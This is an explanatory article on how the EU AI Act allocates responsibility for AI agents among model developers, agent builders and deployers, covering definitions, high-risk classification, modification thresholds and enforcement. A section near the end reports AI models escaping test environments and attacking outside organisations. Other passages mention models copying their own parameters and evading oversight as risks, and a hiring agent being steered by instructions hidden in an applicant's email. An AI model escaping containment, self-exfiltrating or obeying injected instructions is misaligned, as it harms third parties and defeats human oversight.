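# Who is responsible for AI agents under the EU AI Act's value-chain rules

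## How does the AI Act divide responsibility, and where do AI agents fit?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. According to *Actors*, a guide by Austria's communications regulator RTR, the Act's drafters drew on EU product law, such as the rules on medical devices. A company's duties therefore depend on whether it makes a product, sells it on or uses it.

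That scheme fits a lift better than it fits an AI agent. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a general-purpose AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions, often through software tools. An agent asked to arrange a meeting might read a mailbox, check calendars and send the invitations. Several companies usually contribute to such a product. Suppose company M trains a general-purpose model. Company P builds a general office agent on it, adds tools and a memory, and sells the result under its own name. Employer E buys the agent and uses it in its personnel department to sift job applications, where it rejects a good candidate for a bad reason. All three companies contributed to that outcome. Each company's duties under the Act depend on whether the Act is being applied to the model or the system, and on the company's role towards it.

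### Models and systems

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model is a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. A general-purpose AI system, such as P's office agent, builds on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

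Article 3 does not define a plain "AI model". Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, comes closest to a definition. It describes a model as an essential component of a system that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Other companies can therefore build M's model into hundreds of products, and the duties for the model apply alongside the duties for each of those systems.

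### Provider and deployer

The provider of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A company that commissions a system and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if contractors did all the training and testing. For systems, "putting into service" under one's own name also counts. This covers both supplying the system to a customer for first use and the company's own first use, so a company that builds an agent only for its own staff can also be a provider.

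A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. RTR describes the deployer as the one who decides whether and how to use the system. In the example, the deployer is E, not the recruiter at E who types the instructions.

So M starts as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, P as the provider of an AI system and E as a deployer. The Act has an extra label for P, "downstream provider", meaning a system provider that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's. (There are further roles, such as importer and distributor, which matter mainly when a product comes from outside the EU or passes through resellers.)

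One company can hold several of these roles at once. If M builds an office agent on its own model and sells it, M is the provider of both. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, states that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. A narrow exception covers purely internal processes. The process must not be essential to a product or service for others, the use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk, meaning a general-purpose model whose high-impact capabilities bring additional duties for its provider. M could hardly rely on that exception for an agent that screens its own job applicants, and would then be model provider, system provider and deployer. P becomes a deployer when its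 own staff use the agent at work. If E bypasses P and has its IT department build a personnel agent on M's model under E's name, E is both a provider and a deployer.

The combination of roles also affects who supervises. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amendment, the AI Office also has sole charge of a system if its provider, or a company in the same undertaking, made the underlying model. Exceptions include systems related to regulated products. If E bought its agent directly from M, the AI Office would supervise M for both the model and the agent, and a national authority would supervise E. With P between them, P also answers to a national authority.

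### What makes a system high-risk

The heaviest duties on systems fall on those that count as high-risk, and there are two routes into that class.

One route covers regulated products (Article 6(1) and Annex I). A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of the listed EU product laws, or is such a product itself, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The drafters had in mind cases such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Under the Omnibus, systems that serve only convenience, automation or user assistance no longer qualify as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An office agent will rarely be high-risk under this route.

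The other is a list of uses (Article 6(2) and Annex III), and it is the one that matters for E. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, credit scoring, and tools for employment and managing workers, such as software that sorts CVs. A system with a listed use can be exempt under Article 6(3) if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its provider must document its assessment that the system is exempt before the system goes on the market, and must register the system in an EU database.

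Classification begins with the intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary of its draft guidelines, sets out two preliminary questions: whether the product is an AI system, and what purpose its provider has specified. That purpose is established from the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. P's agent may be able to rank job applicants, but that ability does not settle how it is classified. The test is awkward for a general agent, which is sold mainly on its willingness to attempt whatever the customer asks. Article 25 can also move the provider's duties to another company if that company rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system in certain ways.

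The provider of a high-risk system has the longer list of duties. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 16 also requires the provider to draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system, keep the automatic logs it controls, and take corrective action when something is wrong.

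A deployer must use the system according to its instructions. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law-firm summary, also lists assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring how it runs, ensuring data quality, and suspending use and informing others when a risk appears. The European Commission's *Article 26* text also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Much of this depends on the provider having done its part. For example, E cannot follow instructions for screening applicants if P only wrote instructions for booking meetings.

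Far fewer duties apply to P and E outside the high-risk class. The Act's prohibitions still apply, as do transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, which the Omnibus softened from a duty to ensure it. M's duties do not depend on the high-risk class. M must document its model, and if the model carries systemic risk (a status that depends partly on the computation used in training), M must also assess and mitigate that risk and can follow the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to do so.

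### The Commission's answer on agents

None of the definitions in Article 3 mentions agents, and the EU's legislators did not change that when they amended the Act in 2026. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a new annex of codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. The term appears under the code for emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover. Systems based on general-purpose models have their own code, so it is not obvious which of the two covers an ordinary agent.

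In its FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission sees broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and act on it, for instance by issuing function calls (requests to other software). The Commission writes that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and constitutes an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. Agents are therefore "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act". The existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, and the rules for both apply.

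The ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies to agents, and the Commission adds that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. An agent with a high-risk purpose falls under the high-risk rules like any other system. The underlying model is treated separately. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates models as having systemic risk.

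The European Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and an FAQ does not bind a court. The Commission says it cannot be more precise than "typically" because people use the word "agent" loosely, for different kinds of artefact. The law firm ECIJA reported in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note of 12 May, that agents are fully covered. But according to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, after the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, set out the Commission's initial views, observers asked whether agents always qualify as AI systems. There is little doubt that P's product is a system, because it has an interface, tools and a memory. The doubt is more serious for a bare model that M has trained to plan and call tools and then releases as a file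 of weights, with no interface. People may well call that an agent, but on the reasoning of Recital 97 it is still only a model.

### Where the model ends

Calling P's agent a system still leaves open which parts of it belong to M's model and which to the system around it. This matters because a company that changes the model may take on a model provider's duties, while the surrounding software falls under the rules for systems.

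In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how others distinguish models from systems. They found far more definitions of systems than of models, and traced most official wording back to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted. The OECD had stated that its definition deliberately leaves aside questions of liability and responsibility, but the Act uses closely related wording to allocate duties.

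Their own proposal is narrow. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. A part belongs to a model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

Most of an agent's scaffolding, the software around a model that makes it work as an agent, then falls on the system side. This includes P's standing instructions to the model, the database it searches, its memory store, its planning module and its connections to other software. A small trained adapter that P attaches to M's model to tune it for office work falls on the model side, even though P made it and M's original weights stay unchanged. Safety filters can fall on either side. A filter that follows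 fixed rules is a system component, but one that P or M trained has its own parameters, and Sun and colleagues say only that it counts as part of a model in some cases.

The test is clear enough to use, but it has no legal force. The paper that proposes it suggests that the Commission could adopt it through guidelines, and concedes that it does not show how large a change must be before a new model results. Agents also make the test harder to apply in at least two ways.

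The first is the way companies sell models. M may offer what it calls a model but deliver it with filters, standing instructions and ready-made tools. Companies' labels reflect this mix. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that packaging should not change anyone's status, so M keeps a model provider's duties whatever it supplies with the model. That seems right, but it leaves open whether M has also become the provider of a system. The more agent components M includes, the harder it is to argue that P built the agent.

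The second is that an agent's conduct comes from the combination of the model and what is added to it. A model can pass rigorous safety tests and still behave badly once it has memory and access to a mailbox. With tool use, for example, the mechanism that carries out a call is part of the system under the proposed test, yet the Commission treats a model's tool use as a reason to designate the model itself. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, calls for oversight to shift towards the system's "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates what agents do.

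In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the obscene content. In the example used here, that reasoning would place the fault with P.

### When the duties start

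The duties along the chain start on different dates. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which accounts for the Omnibus.

| Date | What starts | Whom it concerns in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | No duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, most prohibitions, AI literacy | P and E |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | M |
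| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules | M and P, in some cases E |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III | P and E, if the agent is high-risk |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I | Probably nobody |

Nobody could enforce M's duties for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office lacked the powers until August 2026, and that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, have a model withdrawn, and fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's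 first tool of choice is still "technical compliance dialogues" with the makers of the most advanced models.

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were also due to apply in August 2026. Days before that date, the legislators postponed them in the Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, E can therefore use P's agent to screen applicants without the high-risk duties applying to either company, but the prohibitions and other EU law, such as data protection law, still apply.

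Some agents will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under the transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The transitional rule suits products that are finished when they are sold. P may replace the model inside its agent several times a year and add tools in between, and any of these updates could be a significant enough change to end the exemption.

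## What must model developers do about agents, and when does a modifier become one?

M has duties as a model provider whether or not anyone builds an agent on its model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies such as P the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

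This is mostly paperwork, and it would be much the same for a model that was never used in an agent. The duties that concern what an agent might do apply to developers of models with systemic risk.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). If M's model took 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, M must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers book computing capacity well in advance, so in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) the Commission asks them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. M may argue that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because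 the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

M must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. M must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The AI Office counts cyberattacks as serious incidents, along with cases where a model copies its own parameters out of its developer's control. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. On that view, M has to assess risk while it is still developing the model, which matters for the dispute over escaped agents.

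The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria measure size and reach, such as the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of business users. But they also include evaluations of the model's capabilities, which cover its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. If M trained a fairly small model to work unattended for days with a browser and a command line, the Commission could designate it even with training compute far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could not rely on autonomy alone, however, and would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models.

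Designation may matter more as the compute threshold becomes outdated. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They doubted that the threshold would keep identifying the right models.

### Agents in the Code of Practice

M can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Signatories still accept that their assessment should cover the software into which others may build the model, including agents, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, because that software shapes the model's effects.

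The Dutch organisation ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Agents matter most for loss of control and cyber offence. Much of the Code's list of risk sources, in Appendix 1.3, could describe an agent. It includes the capabilities to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools (including a computer) and evade human oversight. It also includes conditions outside the model, such as which tools the model can access and how closely people supervise it.

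Measure 3.2 of the Code then requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 governs how hard the tester must try to bring out what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement as matching the tests to both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The suggested methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation while the model runs. If M expects companies to build office agents on its model, it has to test the model with something like a mailbox, not only in a bare chat window.

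That should catch some models that behave well alone but badly once someone adds memory and tools. But it works only for scaffolding that M can foresee. If P builds something else, M will have tested a different agent from the one P sells.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and releasing the model in stages. They also include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Because these are only examples, M could comply without adopting any of the agent-specific techniques.

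The Code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

When a company signs the Code, the European Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code, and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. But signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, which are meant to eventually replace the Code, would do that.

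### When P becomes the provider of a model

Besides wrapping software around M's model, P may fine-tune it, which means training it further, for instance on office correspondence. According to Recital 97, developers can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how much change that takes.

Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, P becomes the provider of the modified model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

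A third of the compute used to train M's model is 10²⁵ FLOP. If P fine-tunes the model with 3×10²¹ FLOP, it uses 0.01% of the original compute and would need more than 3,000 times as much to reach the one-third threshold.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual threshold, a third of that compute, with a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴. For any other model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²², because the Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose above 10²³. The fallback can be much stricter than the usual test. For a model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, it lowers the threshold for modifiers from 3×10²⁴ to about 3.3×10²² FLOP, a factor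 of 90.

| What P does with M's model | Training compute | Share of the original | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds prompts, tools and memory | None | 0% | No |
| Fine-tunes it on office correspondence | 3×10²¹ FLOP | 0.01% | No |
| Trains it much further, knowing M's figure | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | 17% | No |
| Does the same, unable to learn or estimate M's figure | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | Unknown to P | Yes |
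| Retrains it on a very large scale | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP | 40% | Yes |

The line applies only to downstream companies, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If M trains its own model further, it is still the same model and M keeps its duties, however much compute it uses. It can also be unclear who modified a model, because many developers let customers fine-tune one through an online interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, control over the weights "may be" an important factor in deciding this. P might therefore choose the data, pay for the training and still not count as the modifier.

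If P does become a model provider, it has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. But a modified version of a model with systemic risk also carries systemic risk, so P would also have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The *General FAQ* omits these duties, describing a significant modifier's obligations as documenting the modification.

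P can become the provider of M's model without changing it. Suppose M supplies the model to P outside the EU, and P then sells its agent in the EU. M is normally still the model's provider. But if M has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including use in systems sold there, the Commission considers P the provider. A clause in M's licence could therefore make P the provider. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties but do not limit P's in this case, so P would apparently have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen.

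Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes can relieve a modifier of these duties. If E retrains a small open model so heavily that E becomes its provider, but uses the result only to sort its own maintenance requests, E has no duties as a model provider. If E uses it to sift job applicants, the model counts as placed on the market. The exception could never help a modifier of M's model, because any version changed enough to make the modifier a provider carries systemic risk.

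The Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026 the page for the guidelines still carried the original date and showed no later version. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this seems to be a mistake for 18 July 2025, since the day and month match.

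### Can scaffolding change a model?

Prompts, tools and memory require no training, so P could turn M's chat model into an agent that runs overnight without getting any closer to the threshold under the one-third indicator. However, the underlying criterion, a significant change in capabilities, is broader, and the Commission insists on assessing each case individually.

There are some grounds for counting scaffolding as a modification. The Commission treats tool use as relevant when it designates a model, and the Code treats access to tools as a source of systemic risk. It is odd for tools to count when M supplies them but not when P does. The Commission also describes fine-tuning as "one way" of modifying a model, which leaves room for others.

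The better reading is still that scaffolding does not count. The criterion requires a modification of the model, and P's software changes none of the model's parameters. The definition that Sun and colleagues propose would also classify nearly all of that software as part of the system rather than the model. The Commission's reasons for the test support this reading too. It expects a large modification to use a significant amount of data, which is why the modifier must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Neither duty makes sense for a company that has written a long prompt and connected a calendar.

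So M has to account for the scaffolding it can foresee, and P is responsible for the rest under the rules for systems. Those rules impose few duties if P's agent is not high-risk. An unusually capable agent could therefore pose a danger that M could not have tested for and that the model rules do not require P to test for.

Even for training, compute is a debatable measure. Its advantage is that it is a single number a company can estimate before it starts, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Setting the threshold relative to the original model's compute also avoids penalising companies for choosing a large model, since the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger one. It also spares the many companies that make small adaptations from arguing over whether a change was "significant".

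The amount of compute used to change a model is a poor guide to the change's effect. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's trained refusals, which may raise the risk far more than a long run on legal documents would. P could also train M's model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compute that trained the stronger model does not count, but the compute P uses to generate private training data does if the model carries systemic risk. The compute an agent uses while it works does not count either, even though some agents get much of their ability from it.

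The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and concedes that few modifications may currently meet its one-third compute threshold. It could apply the underlying criterion to a dangerous modification below that threshold. But the guidelines expressly allow exceptions to the compute test for what counts as a general-purpose model, and contain no similar passage for modifiers. The *General FAQ* presents the one-third threshold as if it were the rule itself. A company that stayed well under a third would have good reason to object if the Commission pursued it.

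### Enforcement and the escaped agents

The AI Office has used its new powers mainly to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. According to press reports summarized in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the requests covered protection against model theft "by either people or other AI systems" and the access given to outside evaluators.

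The Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models has 36 people and had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

The first hard cases concern agents that no customer had bought. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. One topic of the requests was whether the developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

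The Commission has not opened formal proceedings, although some headlines in October called this an investigation. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the Commission could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fining OpenAI could be complicated because it disclosed its breach before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after that date.

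A larger obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have argued that the Act doesn't cover them. The wording of the exemption supports that argument, as does the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

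Bloomberg's sources argue the opposite, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and M may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. The Commission's view that a model's life begins with pre-training also fits this argument, but its guidelines are not binding and cannot override an article of the Act.

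The outcome may depend on which models the companies were testing. If a lab was testing a further-trained version of a model it already sold, the Commission can argue that it was the same model, already on the market, so the exemption no longer applied. That argument fails for an unreleased model from a new pre-training run. Article 2(8) also withholds the exemption from testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents reached real organisations, their accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a trial of a system for its intended purpose.

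Each developer built the model and ran the test itself, so no one disputes which company was responsible for these agents. If the exemption applies, neither developer breached the Act through the tests, although other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, may still apply.

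## When does building or using an agent bring the duties of a high-risk provider?

A company can become the provider of a high-risk agent by building one or by taking over somebody else's. If P builds a hiring agent on M's model and sells it under its own name, P is a provider from the start under the ordinary definition. P's status does not depend on Article 25, because M supplied only a model and P has not taken over anyone's system. Nor does it depend on the one-third compute test, which concerns who provides the model.

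The answer is less clear if P starts from M's finished chat product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr, an information systems professor writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats this as a change of purpose under Article 25. The tool could also be seen as a new system that the company has developed, with the chat product as a component. The company is the provider on both readings, but M counts as the earlier provider only on Schnurr's, and may then have duties to help the new provider.

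### Taking over an existing system

Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three triggers, which the Omnibus did not change.

The simplest trigger is rebranding. If a recruitment agency puts its own name on P's high-risk hiring agent, the agency becomes the provider, although this rule allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently. The other two triggers contain no such wording, so E could not avoid them through a clause in its purchase contract.

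Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on a provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. For example, E might buy P's hiring agent and add a function that analyses video interviews.

The last trigger matters most for general agents. A company becomes a provider if it takes a system that has not been classified as high-risk and changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The rule expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. E could therefore become a provider without changing any of P's software.

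In each case, the earlier provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". The word "specific" presumably means that P stops being the provider only of the agent as changed by E, and remains the provider of the agents it sells to everyone else. Otherwise, one customer's changes could relieve P of its duties to all the others.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system reaches the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, whoever made the change. If P substantially modifies its own agent, it remains the provider and has the agent assessed again.

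Read literally, "affects" could cover an update that makes the agent more accurate. Schnurr traces the concept of substantial modification to EU product law, where the test in the Commission's Blue Guide is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk. Under the Guide, software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and companies don't have to repeat tests on anything the modification did not affect. If authorities apply the AI Act in the same way, companies would not necessarily have to reassess a modified agent from scratch.

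Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The definition of a substantial modification excludes foreseen changes whether or not the system continues to learn. P therefore has a reason to describe likely changes broadly at the outset, but it must have assessed them as well as listed them. Schnurr points out that P's choice of how broadly to describe them also determines how the burden of later reassessment is divided along the value chain.

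Three common changes to a hiring agent show how much depends on that first assessment.

**A new tool.** Schnurr lists external tools and added scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks. If E connects P's agent to a service that searches applicants' social media accounts, the agent will judge people on data that P never tested it on. That is very likely a substantial modification unless P planned for it. A calendar connection for booking interviews looks harmless by comparison. A mailbox connection is riskier, even if E only wants the agent to send invitations, because an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in an email. That risk is relevant to the cybersecurity requirement. One question in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law with a similar definition of substantial modification, is whether an update opens new routes of attack.

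Suppose E revises the agent's system prompt. Telling the agent to write more politely should make no material difference. Telling it to favour candidates without gaps in their employment could disadvantage women who took parental leave, even though E has trained nothing and written no code. Schnurr gives the related example of a personnel department that uses the vendor's own settings to adjust scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. If P tested the agent across the range of those settings, P foresaw the change and E remains a deployer. It is hard to see how P could test the full range of instructions that E could type into a system prompt.

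**A replaced model.** If P swaps M's model for a newer version and the agent then ranks candidates quite differently, P needs a new assessment unless the original one covered such a replacement. If P's product lets customers choose the model and E picks one that P never assessed, E may become the provider. M may also update its model without changing the product name. Because M is a third party whose update may substantially modify P's system, a literal reading could make M the provider of a hiring agent it has never seen. Holding P responsible for choosing a model that can change without notice would be more sensible, but the text does not rule out the literal reading.

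Several small updates might together amount to a large one. Schnurr wants routine changes to stay outside the regime, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews to catch changes that add up. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared, and software companies have an interest in a high threshold for updates. CERRE states that the members bear no responsibility for the content. Schnurr also acknowledges that periodic reviews would add to companies' work.

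### When a general agent is already high-risk

For a general office agent, it matters more whether the agent was already high-risk before E became involved. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, it often would have been.

Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and its materials do not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses, and the system as high-risk. This applies especially when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The Commission also looks at contracts and usage policies.

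According to the European Commission, P cannot avoid a high-risk provider's duties merely by stating that high-risk uses are excluded if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. P must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. For example, a contract term prohibiting use of the agent for hiring would not be enough if a sales video showed the agent ranking CVs.

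The Commission has good grounds to rely on that video, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales materials. Its reliance on foreseeable uses is easier to challenge. Under the same draft, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside the intended purpose, and a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its purpose, as its provider defines it, includes none of the listed uses. If P has never mentioned hiring, the fact that customers will predictably try it does not show that P intended it. The Commission could reply that an offer to handle any office task includes sorting applications. That reading is fair if the offer is unlimited, but weaker if P describes a handful of tasks and says nothing about the rest.

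In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper argues, by contrast, that the user of a multi-purpose tool decides what to do with it, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The firm thinks the Commission's draft largely confirms this. It also concedes that the draft effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes, and that many providers expressly advertise theirs for recruitment and other sensitive work.

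The concession is more convincing than the main argument. Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends. A user who changes that purpose can become a provider, but using an agent for hiring doesn't change its purpose if the provider's purpose already included hiring. DLA Piper's position holds for an agent whose provider has properly excluded hiring. If the agent is sold as able to do anything, the draft places the duties on the seller.

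### Hiring tasks and combined systems

Only some of an agent's work in a personnel department is high-risk. According to DLA Piper's account of the draft, tools that filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, while tools that only structure CV data, detect duplicates or plan interviews may not be. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), another law-firm commentary, also classes automated searches for candidates on social networks as high-risk.

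The agent would remain high-risk even if a recruiter checked every rejection. The European Commission regards human involvement as relevant only to showing that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. An agent that judges applicants' suitability also profiles them, because it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their likely performance at work. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3).

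P also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting the work between components. Suppose one component extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third drafts the replies. The extraction component might qualify for an exemption on its own. But the Commission assesses the components as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It expressly applies this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

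A separate passage is stricter, denying exemptions to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that proviso. It refers back to paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, but the drafters must have meant paragraph 75, which concerns combined systems. Read alone, the passage would remove the exemption even from a duplicate detector once an agent could call it. That cannot be quite right, because the Commission also allows exemptions for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

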